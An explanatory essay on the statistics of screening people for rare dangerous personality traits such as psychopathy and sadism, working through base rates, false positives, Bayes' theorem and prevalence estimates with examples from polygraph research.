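# Base rates and false positives in screening for rare dangerous traits

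## What screening for dangerous traits means

Screening for dangerous traits means giving everyone in a group, such as candidates for high office, the same test to find the few whose personality would make them dangerous in that role. The best-known proposal comes from Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They want psychologists to develop measures of malevolent traits, meaning lasting dispositions to disregard the suffering of others or to enjoy it. The measures should be "manipulation-proof", so that a clever person cannot pass by lying. Institutions would then use them on people whose decisions have far-reaching effects, such as heads of government, chief executives and those who oversee the most powerful technology. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks from malevolent actors*, suggests that non-malevolence could become a condition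 of holding political office, and adds that it knows of very little work on the subject.

Hitler, Mao and Stalin were all extremely narcissistic and personally cruel, and millions died under each of them. Althaus and Baumann grant that these examples prove little by themselves, since extremist ideology or political instability may explain the atrocities better, and historians may see cruelty more readily in a leader who did great harm. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less damage, so who leads a country probably matters, at least in an autocracy.

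Most of the argument concerns the future, though. People with these traits take more risks and are readier to make threats, which is dangerous in an international crisis or in a project to build advanced AI. Technology could also remove the limits that have so far constrained cruel rulers. Past dictators had rivals, and they died. A dictator who commanded advanced AI and had some means of escaping death might face neither limit. If that dictator were a sadist, nobody would be left to stop the cruelty, and Althaus and Baumann argue that this could lead to suffering on a scale without precedent. They call the specific scenarios speculative, and the evidence that malevolent leaders make war or institutional decay more likely "fairly weak". *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, a later essay on the same danger, distinguishes two conditions, that sadistic agents exist and that they gain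 decisive influence, of which screening affects only the second.

Althaus and Baumann also list possible problems with screening. A government could brand its opponents psychopaths. It may be unfair to exclude people for an innate disposition when they have done nothing. And any imperfect test will label some harmless people highly malevolent and pass some malevolent people. They give this last point one sentence and no numbers, although a screen that wrongly bars two people for every tyrant it stops is very different from one that wrongly bars two thousand.

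### The traits

Psychologists usually group the dispositions in question as the Dark Tetrad, four traits that overlap heavily. Dębski, Pałczyński and colleagues (2026), in *Short Dark Tetrad*, a study of a standard questionnaire, describe them along the following lines:

- **Psychopathy** joins callousness and a lack of remorse to impulsive, rule-breaking behaviour.
- **Sadism** is the tendency to take pleasure in causing or watching suffering.
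- **Narcissism** is a grand view of oneself, with a sense of entitlement and a hunger for admiration.
- **Machiavellianism** is a cold, cynical readiness to manipulate other people for one's own ends.

Some researchers find the term "dark" sensational and prefer "antagonistic", which is used in *Self-Construal as a Predictor of Antagonistic Personality Traits*. Sadism is distinct because a sadist enjoys other people's pain and wants it to happen, whereas a callous person is indifferent to it.

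All four traits come in degrees. The questionnaire that Dębski and colleagues studied has 28 statements, seven for each trait, and people rate their agreement on a five-point scale. Agreeing with "I like to show off every now and then" raises the narcissism score, and agreeing with "Some people deserve to suffer" raises the sadism score. Many ordinary people would agree with at least one of these. Althaus and Baumann write that many of us enjoy a political opponent's harmless mishap but very few would enjoy watching torture, and they use "malevolent" for those few.

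Someone has to draw the line between people labeled "dangerous" and people labeled "harmless." Statistical searches for a natural gap between psychopaths and everyone else have mostly found a smooth gradient, so the line's position is a choice. People just above and just below it hardly differ. Moving the line also changes how many people count as having the trait, even before anyone is tested.

Screeners must also choose which traits to measure. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, one of the most common instruments, has 20 items in two groups, one covering cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other covering impulsiveness, quick anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann suspect that the most dangerous people score high on the cruelty items and low on the impulsiveness items, because people who cannot control themselves seldom stay out of trouble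 long enough to gain power. If they are right, a high total score is a poor guide to the danger they have in mind.

### Screening, investigating and predicting

A screen covers everyone in a group, including the great majority whom nobody suspects, whereas an investigation starts from an event or from evidence that points to a particular person. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by the US National Research Council, emphasises this difference in assessing the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily signs while a person answers questions. An investigator can ask a suspect, "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and both know what a truthful answer would be. An examiner who screens employees has no specific event to ask about, so the examiner asks whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee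 may not be sure what counts.

Suspects are also much more likely to be guilty than employees tested only because of their job. In its illustrations, the National Research Council assumed that one in two criminal suspects was guilty and that one in a thousand national laboratory employees was a spy. Evidence from one setting is therefore a poor guide to the other. The Council estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, all of which involved specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and concluded that these studies did not justify any generalisation to screening.

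Screening for a trait is even harder than screening for spies. Espionage is an act, and documents or a confession may eventually settle whether someone committed it. Observers have to infer a trait from conduct, and a callous person may never have had the opportunity to do serious harm. Identifying a future tyrant with a test therefore takes two inferences, one from the score to the trait and one from the trait to what the person would do with power. Figures for a test's accuracy cover only the first. The Council encountered the second problem when it examined polygraph tests of job applicants, in which agencies use answers about past behaviour, such as drug use, to predict later violations of a different kind, such as leaking secrets. It looked for a plausible theory connecting the two, and for evidence, and found neither. People with no malevolent traits can also do terrible things out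 of conviction or incompetence.

### The four outcomes of a test

Any yes-or-no test has four possible outcomes. The letters stand for the number of people in each box.

| | Has the trait | Does not have the trait |
|---|---|---|
| **Test flags the person** | True positive (a) | False positive (b): a harmless person whom the test flags |
| **Test clears the person** | False negative (c): a missed case | True negative (d) |

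Nobody can fill in the table until they have defined the target. The US Department of Energy screened staff at its weapons laboratories with a polygraph test for espionage and sabotage. Among the first 2,000 people, 85 showed reactions that called for more testing. All 85 admitted to minor lapses, and examiners then cleared them. Some officials counted these cases as successes. But if the target was serious breaches of security, all 85 were false positives, unless one of them was hiding something worse. They were true positives if the target was any lapse at all, but then the test presumably missed a great many people, because by most accounts almost everyone who has held a security clearance has committed some minor infraction. The National Research Council found no stable agreement on the target in any agency that used the test. A screen for malevolent traits would have the same problem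 if its designers didn't define the target precisely.

Once the target is fixed, two numbers describe how well a test distinguishes people who have the trait from people who don't. **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the trait whom the test flags, a/(a + c). **Specificity** is the share of people without the trait whom the test clears, d/(b + d). The **false positive rate** is the share of people without the trait whom the test flags, b/(b + d), which equals one minus the specificity.

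All the calculations that follow use an **example test** with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 16%. It catches 80 of every 100 dangerous people and wrongly flags 16 of every 100 harmless ones. These rates come from the National Research Council's report, in which 10,000 imaginary criminal suspects, half of them guilty, take a polygraph test. Of the 5,000 guilty suspects, 4,000 fail, and so do 800 of the 5,000 innocent ones. The Council deliberately assumed more accuracy than the research gave it reason to expect, and the trade-offs in screening were still unpleasant. The same arithmetic applies to any test with these two rates, which an interview or a background check could in principle have. Whether any measure of malevolent traits has them, once candidates have a reason to fake their answers, is a separate question.

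### Cut-off and overall accuracy

Most tests produce a score, and somebody has to choose the **cut-off**, the score at or above which the test flags a person. A higher cut-off wrongly flags fewer harmless people but misses more dangerous ones. The example test uses one of many possible cut-offs. With a stricter one, the Council's imaginary polygraph catches 50% of the guilty and wrongly flags 3.4% of the innocent. With an even stricter one, it catches 20% of the guilty and wrongly flags about 0.4% of the innocent.

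This cut-off, which sets how much evidence it takes to flag someone, is separate from the line that defines who is dangerous. The Council called the cut-off a policy choice and found that agencies using the polygraph showed little awareness of having made one. The cut-off can also vary without anyone deciding that it should. In an experiment that the Council describes, Szucko and Kleinmuntz had six experienced interpreters rate the same polygraph charts from 15 guilty and 15 innocent people. With the threshold for failing set at the same point on the rating scale, the most cautious interpreter would have failed 27% of the innocent people and the most suspicious 76%.

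Comparing two tests fairly requires a measure that does not depend on the choice of cut-off. The usual one is the **AUC**, or "area under the curve", where the curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the trait scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The example test belongs to an instrument with an AUC of 0.90. The National Research Council found a median AUC of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data on real polygraphs, and it expected accuracy in actual screening to be lower.

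The percentage of correct results is a nearly useless measure when the target is rare. If 10 people in 10,000 are spies, an examiner who passes everyone without looking is right 99.9% of the time. At its strictest setting, the Council's polygraph is right in 99.5% of cases, but eight of the ten spies still pass.

### From the test to the person

Sensitivity and the false positive rate describe the test, but an official judging a flagged candidate needs the **positive predictive value**, the share of flagged people who have the trait, or a/(a + b). It is easy to confuse with sensitivity because both have the true positives as the numerator. Sensitivity is their share of all people with the trait, while the positive predictive value is their share of all people flagged, so a sensitivity of 80% does not mean that a flagged person has an 80% chance of being dangerous.

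The two can differ widely because the positive predictive value also depends on the **base rate**, the share of the people being screened who really have the trait, or (a + c) divided by everyone in the table. Studying the test alone can't reveal the base rate because it depends on who is tested, and it may differ between the general public, a company's managers and the candidates for a presidency.

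The **likelihood ratio** is a test's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. A flag multiplies the odds that a person has the trait, which start at the base rate, by this ratio. Odds compare the number of people who have the trait with the number who do not, so a share of one in four is odds of 1 to 3. If the ratio were 1, a flag would be worthless because the test would flag people with and without the trait equally often. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era*, a review of virus testing, points out that the ratio is useful for comparing tests across populations because it does not depend on how common a condition is.

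For the example test, the ratio is 0.80 divided by 0.16, or 5, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone has the trait by 5. This applies both to a suspect with strong evidence against them and to a candidate nobody knows anything about, provided the test works equally well in both groups. But if the odds were very small to begin with, they can still be small after the flag, which is why most people flagged in a screen for a rare trait are harmless.

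## How many of the people flagged are harmless

Suppose 10,000 people apply for positions of great power and 10 of them are dangerous. All 10,000 take the example test, which catches 80% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones.

The test flags 8 of the 10 dangerous people. It also flags 16% of the 9,990 harmless people, or about 1,598. Of the 1,606 people flagged, 8 are dangerous, so a flagged person has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, or 1 in 201.

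| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| **Cleared** | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| **Total** | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The National Research Council published the same table in its review of the polygraph, but with spies among government employees instead of dangerous candidates. The figures are averages, so in a real group the test might catch all ten or only six.

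Most flags are wrong because the 16% false positive rate applies to 9,990 harmless people, while the 80% sensitivity applies to only ten dangerous ones. Raising the sensitivity hardly helps, because nearly all the flags come from the harmless group. A test that caught all ten dangerous people, with the same false positive rate, would produce 1,608 flags, of which 10, or about 0.6%, would be correct.

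Testing fewer people doesn't make a flag more likely to be correct unless the smaller group contains a larger share of dangerous people. In 2002 a commission led by former FBI director William Webster recommended polygraph tests only for the staff who could pose the greatest risk to national security, and claimed that this "minimizes the risk of false positives". The National Research Council objected that the policy would reduce the number of false positives but not the chance that any particular flag is false. With 1,000 candidates, one of them dangerous, the example test flags about 160 harmless people instead of 1,598, but 99.5% of the flags are still wrong.

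### Bayes' theorem

The same calculation works for any group and any test. Write N for the number of people, p for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. The group contains N × p dangerous people, and the test flags a share s of them. It also contains N × (1 − p) harmless people, and the test flags a share f of those. Among the people with a flag, the odds of being dangerous are therefore

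N × p × s to N × (1 − p) × f.

Dividing one side by the other cancels N, which is why the size of the group made no difference above. What remains is a product of two fractions:

**odds after a flag = p/(1 − p) × s/f = odds before the test × likelihood ratio**

This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. In the group of 10,000, the odds that a person has the trait start at 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The example test has a likelihood ratio of 5, so a flag raises them to 5 to 999. The share of flagged people who have the trait is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 5/1,004, or about 0.5%, as before.

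With the same test and other base rates, the results look very different:

| Base rate | Odds before | Odds after a flag | Dangerous people flagged, per 10,000 tested | Harmless people flagged, per 10,000 tested | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 5 to 999 | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 5 to 99 | 80 | 1,584 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 5 to 9 | 800 | 1,440 | 36% |
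| 50% | 1 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 4,000 | 800 | 83% |

When the base rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, the number of harmless people flagged hardly changes, while the number of dangerous people caught rises a hundredfold. A flagged person is more likely to be dangerous at the higher rate almost entirely because there are more dangerous people to find.

A flag from the example test multiplies the odds that a person is dangerous by five, whatever the base rate. The probability rises by a smaller factor when the base rate is higher, from 1% to about 4.8% but from 50% to about 83%. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong once the base rate passes 1 in 6, because a base rate of 1 in 6 means odds of 1 to 5, and multiplying those odds by five makes them even.

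People can therefore agree about a test's accuracy and still disagree about what to do with its results. Someone who thinks 1 in 10 serious contenders for supreme power is dangerous should put the chance that a flagged contender is dangerous at 36%. Someone who thinks the figure is 1 in 1,000 should put that chance at 0.5%.

### The false positive index

The National Research Council expressed its results as a **false positive index**, the number of harmless people a test flags for each dangerous person it catches (b/a in the four-outcome table). The positive predictive value equals 1/(1 + index), but the index has the advantage of counting people. In the central example, the test flags about 200 harmless people for each dangerous person it catches (1,598/8).

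The Council's example uses the same test and cut-off for two imaginary groups of 10,000 people. The index is 0.2 for criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, and 200 for laboratory employees, ten of whom are spies. With a weaker test that has an AUC of 0.80 and a cut-off that catches half of the guilty, 81% of the suspects who fail are guilty, but only 0.4% of the employees who fail are spies.

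To calculate the index for many different tests, the National Research Council estimated each test's error rates from its AUC, using a simple model called the "equivariance binormal" model, which it explains in an appendix. In this model, the scores of guilty people and the scores of innocent people each form a bell curve, with different averages but the same spread. The AUC determines how far apart the averages are. At an AUC of 0.90, they are about 1.8 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). A cut-off is a vertical line through both curves. The sensitivity is the share of guilty people whose scores fall to the right of the line, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent people whose scores do.

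The Council chose this model for convenience and warned readers not to take the exact numbers literally, though it expected any realistic alternative to give results of the same order of magnitude. Rounding also changes the numbers slightly. For a test with an AUC of 0.90 that catches 80% of the guilty, the model gives a false positive rate of about 16.6%, which makes the index 208 instead of 200.

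For a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the National Research Council calculated these values of the index:

| AUC | Cut-off catches 80% | Cut-off catches 50% | Cut-off catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 208 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 452 | 232 | 104 |
| 0.70 | 634 | 411 | 240 |
| 0.60 | 741 | 545 | 370 |

A better test and a stricter cut-off both help, although the lowest figure in the table, 20, comes from a test that misses eight in ten spies. But if the base rate is 1 in 2, every number in the table falls by a factor of about 1,000. The worst of these tests, only a little better than guessing, then has an index of 0.74. A very poor test used on suspects therefore implicates fewer innocent people per guilty person than an excellent test used on employees. The National Research Council concluded that the base rate is "by far the most important" of the three factors.

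By Bayes' theorem, the index (the number of harmless people flagged for each dangerous one) equals the odds against a person's being dangerous, divided by the likelihood ratio. When the base rate is already low, halving either it or the likelihood ratio roughly doubles the index. The base rate matters more in practice because it varies more. The odds against a person's being dangerous differ about a thousandfold between suspects (1 to 1) and employees (999 to 1), whereas the likelihood ratios in the Council's table range only from about 1.3 to 50. Someone who designs a screen can probably gain more by choosing carefully whom to test than by refining the questions.

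The base rate may also be well below 1 in 1,000. The Council noted that one major spy had been caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. If the true rate were ten times as high, or 1 in 10,000, the example test would flag about 2,000 innocent agents for each spy it caught.

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds that a person is dangerous start at 1 to 999, so a test needs a likelihood ratio of 999 for half of the people it flags to be dangerous. If the sensitivity stays at 80%, the false positive rate has to fall from 16% to 0.80/999, or about 0.08%. Among 10,000 people, the test could flag only 8 of the 9,990 who are harmless. On the Council's model, this requires an AUC of about 0.998, far above the median of 0.86 that the Council found for polygraphs in the laboratory.

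Adjusting the cut-off on the example test would not achieve this in any useful way. The model does contain a cut-off so strict that half of the flags are right, but at that setting the test catches roughly 1 dangerous person in 250. (The far ends of a bell curve are where the model deserves least trust, so this is only a rough figure.)

### Can a valid test be worse than no test?

In *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), Rosen used suicide to illustrate the limits on predicting any infrequent behaviour. Meehl and Rosen extended this into a general criticism of psychological testing in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than people could make from the base rate alone. They wrote that they could seldom tell whether a published test met this standard,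 because its developers "virtually never" reported base rates.

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the example test is less accurate than calling everyone harmless. Among 10,000 people, the test makes 1,600 mistakes (1,598 false positives and 2 missed cases), so it is right 84% of the time. Calling them all harmless produces ten mistakes and is right 99.9% of the time.

Screening can produce more errors than assuming no one has the trait, even when the trait isn't very rare. In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, Meehl (1956) described a test sign that correctly flags 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others. In a clinic where 10% of patients are psychotic, a clinician relying on the sign would be wrong about 15% of patients, while one who never diagnosed psychosis would be wrong about 10%.

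A little algebra gives the exact condition. Calling everyone harmless produces N × p mistakes, one for each dangerous person. The test produces N × p × (1 − s) missed cases and N × (1 − p) × f false positives. The test makes fewer mistakes in total when

p/(1 − p) > f/s.

This is also the condition for a flag to be more likely right than wrong, because the test and the policy of clearing everyone disagree only about the people the test flags. The test is therefore more accurate than the policy only if most of its flags are correct. For the example test, that again means a base rate above 1 in 6.

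Meehl also showed that improving a test can increase the number of mistakes. In his example, psychologists revise an index of schizophrenia so that it detects an extra 20% of schizophrenic patients, while its false positive rate rises by only 5 percentage points. In a clinic where one patient in ten is schizophrenic, 1,000 patients include 100 with the condition and 900 without. The revised index finds 20 more of the 100 but mislabels 45 more of the 900, so it makes 25 more mistakes than the old one.

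Meehl also mentioned an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 patients in eight years, none of whom had committed suicide. He doubted that scoring indicators of suicide was worth the staff's skilled time unless the indicators were nearly infallible. He assumed throughout that the error rates were known exactly and that the tests did distinguish the two groups, so these problems do not come from small samples or badly made tests.

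One objection is that this way of counting treats all mistakes as equally bad. A harmless candidate who is flagged may lose a job, which is a real harm, but a dangerous one who is missed might become a tyrant. If the only aim is to be right as often as possible, the best cut-off at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 flags almost nobody. In the National Research Council's example, the share of correct results rises as the cut-off gets stricter, even though more spies get through.

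Meehl acknowledged in a footnote that his condition holds only if neither kind of error is worse than the other. Otherwise, he wrote, the tester should decide how many of the milder errors are acceptable to avoid one of the graver ones, and put that number into the formula. For the example test at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the break-even number is about 200, the same as the false positive index, so the test does better than clearing everyone if missing one dangerous person is worse than wrongly flagging 200 harmless ones. Many people would accept that exchange to identify a future dictator with nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone would accept it for a middle manager.

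Meehl and Rosen's argument shows that the percentage of correct results can't by itself justify a screen for a rare trait. Whether the screen is worth having depends on how much harm each error does, which depends on what happens to the people flagged. A false positive that leads to an extra interview is much easier to justify than one that ends a career.

### Mistaking the test's accuracy for the person's risk

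Many people who see a positive result skip the calculation. Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to treat the sensitivity of a sign as if it were its positive predictive value. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an official who made this mistake with the example test would overestimate the probability that a flagged candidate is dangerous by a factor of 160. Psychologists call the failure to account for the base rate **base-rate neglect**, or the base-rate fallacy.

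In a 1978 experiment, researchers told 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%. The researchers asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease, if nothing is known about the person's symptoms. Almost half answered 95%, and the average answer was 56%.

The right answer is about 2% if the test detects everyone who is ill, and only 11 people gave it. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive. The popular answer, 95%, is instead the share of healthy people who test negative.

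The puzzle's design could partly explain this result. The question does not give the test's sensitivity, and the respondents were solving a hypothetical problem with somebody else's numbers. In other experiments, people used base rates to some extent, but only when the experimenter supplied them, and even irrelevant base rates then influenced their judgments.

*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993) addresses this objection with an experiment in which participants judged personality, tried to be accurate and estimated the base rates themselves. The design relies on the fact that the share of As who are Bs can equal the share of Bs who are As only if As and Bs are equally common. If someone estimates that 80% of sadists enjoy humiliating waiters and that 80% of people who enjoy humiliating waiters are sadists, they must believe, to be consistent, that the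 two groups are the same size. The researchers compared each participant's answers with one another and found that participants equated the two shares but not the two base rates, which means that they neglected base rates they had estimated themselves.

This is closer to the position of a selection board. The board would have its own impression of how common dangerous people are, and would hear that a candidate had failed a test with "80% sensitivity". It would probably understand the result better in whole numbers, such as that one of every 201 people who fail this test is dangerous.

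### What a flag does tell

A flag from the example test is still evidence, since it multiplies the odds that a person is dangerous by five. If an investigator has time to examine 1,606 of the 10,000 candidates, a random selection would include one or two dangerous people on average, whereas the 1,606 people the test flags include eight.

The National Research Council recommended that, if agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, they should treat a positive result as a reason for a detailed investigation, not as the basis for a decision about someone's job. Doctors often screen this way because they can follow a cheap test with a more accurate one that is too expensive or invasive to give to everybody. The Council found that no such follow-up test existed for the polygraph.

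After a flag, the odds that a person is dangerous are 5 to 999, so by Bayes' theorem the evidence from a follow-up investigation must multiply them by about 200 to make them even. A second flag from an equally good test would raise the odds to 25 to 999, a probability of about 2.4%, and only if the second test's errors were unrelated to those of the first. The errors may well be related, since a blunt but harmless person who seems callous on a questionnaire could easily seem callous in an interview too.

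The test clears 20% of dangerous people and 84% of harmless ones, so a clear result reduces the odds that someone is dangerous to about a quarter (0.20/0.84) of what they were. Two of the 8,394 people it clears are dangerous. That is 1 in 4,197, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test and 1 in 201 among those flagged.

A clear result only raises the probability that a candidate is harmless from 99.9% to 99.98%. The National Research Council encountered a widespread belief in several federal agencies that passing a polygraph "cleared" a person of suspicion, and it warned that agencies should not relax their other precautions because of a negative result. In the example, two dangerous people pass the test, and colleagues who trust it may then watch them less closely.

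## Estimating how common the trait is

The central example assumes that 1 person in 1,000 is dangerous, but nobody has measured that figure. Psychologists have instead measured how many ordinary adults count as psychopaths, and their estimates range from none to one in five.

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 adults in 16 samples, none of them from prisons or clinics. The combined rate of psychopathy was 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) from 1.6% to 7.9%. The rate was 1.2% (0% to 3.7%) in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised or its shorter screening version, and 5.4% (1.9% to 9.5%) in studies that used other instruments, mostly questionnaires.

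To score the Checklist, a clinician interviews the person, reads their records and gives each of the 20 items 0, 1 or 2 points. The usual cutoff for psychopathy is 30 points out of 40. On questionnaires, people rate themselves, and many questionnaires have no validated cutoff.

The instrument may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also tested different kinds of people. The rate was 1.9% in samples of the general community, 8.1% among university students and higher still in three samples from organisations. When the researchers included both factors in one statistical model, the kind of sample still had a clear effect, while the effect of the instrument narrowly missed the conventional threshold for significance. Sixteen samples are too few to separate the two effects confidently.

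Neither rate fits candidates for power very well. Robert Hare developed the Checklist with prisoners, and a ruthless executive with a clean record scores nothing on its items about juvenile delinquency and revoked parole. Reaching 30 points also requires scoring on at least 15 items, more than either the callousness group or the impulsiveness group contains. So someone who is extremely callous but has perfect self-control, the kind of person who worries Althaus and Baumann most, can't qualify.

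Questionnaire rates depend heavily on the cutoff researchers choose. Fritzon and colleagues, who reported the highest rate, 21%, counted anyone who scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* that if scores follow a bell curve, 6.7% of people will always score that high. If everyone in a country became kinder by the same amount, and researchers updated the average, the rate would still be 6.7%.

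Sanz-García and colleagues applied six definitions of psychopathy to the same 682 Spanish adults, who had filled in a standard personality questionnaire. They turned each definition into a list of traits, such as low altruism, low modesty and a taste for excitement. In most versions, a person counted as a clinical psychopath if they were at least one standard deviation from the average on about three-quarters of the traits. Depending on the definition, between 0% and 1.0% of people qualified, with an average of 0.55%. Lowering the threshold to about 60% of the traits added another 0.3% to 4.2% of people.

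These are very small numbers of people, since 1.0% of 682 is seven. The sample also wasn't random, because psychology students recruited their own relatives and friends. But the result is close to the weighted average of 0.27% from three earlier community studies with similarly strict definitions.

With the example test, the choice among these rates has large consequences:

| Rate of psychopathy | Where it comes from | Harmless people flagged per true case caught | Positive predictive value |
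|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | All instruments | 4 | 19% |
| 1.2% | Psychopathy Checklist | 16 | 5.7% |
| 0.27% | Community samples, strict definitions | 74 | 1.3% |

Estimates of narcissistic personality disorder vary for a similar reason. A diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms. Trull and colleagues analysed interviews with 43,093 American adults. The rate was 6.2% if only one symptom had to cause social or occupational problems, and 1.0% if every symptom counted towards the diagnosis had to cause distress or impairment. In a later meta-analysis, Winsper and colleagues used the stricter figure for this sample and estimated an overall rate of 1.9%, with an interval from 0.1% to 5.6%.

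The impairment rule makes sense in a clinic, where doctors want to find people who need help. It is counterproductive in a screen for power, because a grandiose, exploitative person whose personality causes them no trouble probably has a better chance of gaining power than one who is impaired. The higher figure is therefore more relevant here, though most of the people it includes will never hurt anyone on a large scale.

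### Is psychopathy a real category?

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who wrote *Psychopathy Unmasked*, thinks researchers who count psychopaths are counting something that doesn't exist. In his essay "There Are No Psychopaths", which Cooperman (2026) discusses in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, Larsen argues that experiments have refuted or failed to support virtually every claim about psychopathy. He writes that people with the diagnosis do as well as anyone else in empathy experiments, and that measurements of their skin conductance, heart rate and brain activity don't show the shallow emotions the theory predicts. Larsen also rejects the standard portrait of the serial killer Ted Bundy as a calm, charming man without a conscience. Bundy had delusions, violent sexual urges, low self-esteem and a history of substance misuse.

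Cooperman wonders whether the experiments are too simple to distinguish real empathy from a good imitation, and how many true psychopaths would volunteer for a study and answer candidly. Those doubts are fair and make the theory harder to test, but they are not a reason to believe it.

Many psychologists had already stopped treating psychopathy as a distinct category and instead treated it as a set of traits that vary by degree. They cite the failed searches for a natural gap between psychopaths and other people, and evidence that psychopathy scores correlate with ordinary dimensions of personality, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Tall people are not a natural category either, but doctors can measure height, and it has practical effects.

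That is a good answer to the claim that psychopaths are not a separate kind of person, but a weaker answer to Larsen's point about the experiments. If high scorers feel as much for others as everyone else does, their scores don't mean what the name suggests. A screen could still work if high scorers do more harm when they get the chance, because it only needs to predict conduct. But its designers could not then replace the questionnaire with a laboratory test of empathy.

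When a trait is continuous, its base rate can depend heavily on where the cutoff is set. On a bell curve, 16% of people score at least one standard deviation above the average, 2.3% at least two and 0.13% at least three. Moving the cutoff from one to three standard deviations therefore makes the trait about 120 times rarer. Real scores may not follow a bell curve that far from the average, which is presumably where future tyrants would be.

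Researchers can also base the cutoff on the statements people endorse, so that it is clear what a person must say to be included. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler study the "Dark Factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly at other people's expense. More than two million people have taken their test online, and about 3% average at least 4 out of 5. Someone who agrees with every callous or vengeful statement and disagrees with every kind one would score 4. These people chose to take the test, so the 3% figure may not hold for the public.

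### Why a test exaggerates a rare trait

Even with a clear definition, the share of people who test positive can be far from the share who have the trait. Suppose that 1% of a population has it and everyone takes the example test. The test flags 0.8% of the population correctly and 15.84% wrongly, or 16.64% in total. A researcher who reported this total as the prevalence would overstate the true figure almost 17-fold. If nobody had the trait, the test would still flag 16% of the population.

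Missed cases lower the estimate only slightly when the trait is rare. If the true rate is 1%, a test that missed every case would lower the estimate by one percentage point, and a false positive rate of 2% would more than offset that. False positives can therefore easily outweigh any amount of hiding by respondents, which people often cite as a reason that surveys must underestimate dark traits. With the example test, the estimate is too high when the true rate is below about 44% and too low when it is above that.

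Anyone who knows a test's error rates can correct for them. As before, p is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Write q for the share of people whom the test flags. Then

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f,

and solving for p gives

**p = (q − f)/(s − f).**

This is the **Rogan-Gladen correction**, named after the two epidemiologists who published it in 1978. The numerator subtracts from q the share of people who would be flagged if everyone were harmless. The denominator is how much q would rise if everyone went from harmless to dangerous. In the example, the estimate is (0.1664 − 0.16)/(0.80 − 0.16) = 0.0064/0.64 = 1%, which matches the true rate.

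But this works only because the false positive rate is known exactly. If the test flags 16.64% of people and researchers are slightly wrong about f, they get very different answers:

| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected estimate of the base rate |
|---|---|
| 14% | 4.0% |
| 15% | 2.5% |
| 16% | 1.0% |
| 17% | −0.6% |

If researchers assume a false positive rate that is one percentage point too low, their estimate will be two and a half times too high, and if the rate they assume is one point too high, the estimate will be negative. Mistakes about the sensitivity matter much less. If they assumed a sensitivity of 70% instead of 80%, they would get an estimate of 1.2%, and if they assumed 90%, they would get 0.9%.

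To measure the false positive rate to within one percentage point, researchers would have to test about 5,000 people already known to be harmless. Confirming that people are harmless would take a better test, which they could use to measure the base rate directly. The false positive rate might also differ in another country or with another way of recruiting people. Even if the error rates were known exactly and the true base rate were 1%, chance could easily put the corrected estimate from a survey of 1,000 people anywhere from zero to about 4.6%.

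The correction is much more reliable when the false positive rate is far below the base rate. To find out how common a rare trait is, researchers therefore need an instrument that almost never flags a harmless person, even if it misses many real cases.

A small false positive rate could explain the whole difference between the questionnaire and Checklist estimates. If 1.2% of people were psychopaths and the questionnaires identified 80% of them, a false positive rate of 4.5% would produce the observed 5.4%. This calculation assumes the Checklist is accurate, which is doubtful for the reasons above.

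### Cruel wishes in surveys

Surveys that ask directly about cruelty produce alarming percentages. Among more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries who took a short version of the Dark Factor test, 16.7% agreed (6.4% strongly) that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked received two, and about 12% denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. In a 2021 German household survey, about 12% said that they take revenge when seriously wronged.

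The example test happens to flag almost exactly 16.7% of people when 1% have the trait. If the question about hell had the same error rates as that test, the corrected estimate would be 1.1%. Nobody has measured the question's error rates, so the true share could be close to zero or several times higher than 1.1%. The calculation shows that 16.7% agreement is compatible with a very small number of sadists.

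A harmless person might agree with the statement. It mentions only "some people", so a respondent may think of a war criminal, or of the man who beat their sister. Others may treat the mention of hell as a figure of speech for being very angry. In the questionnaire, the item belongs to a group that covers resentment, among other things, and isn't classified as a measure of sadism.

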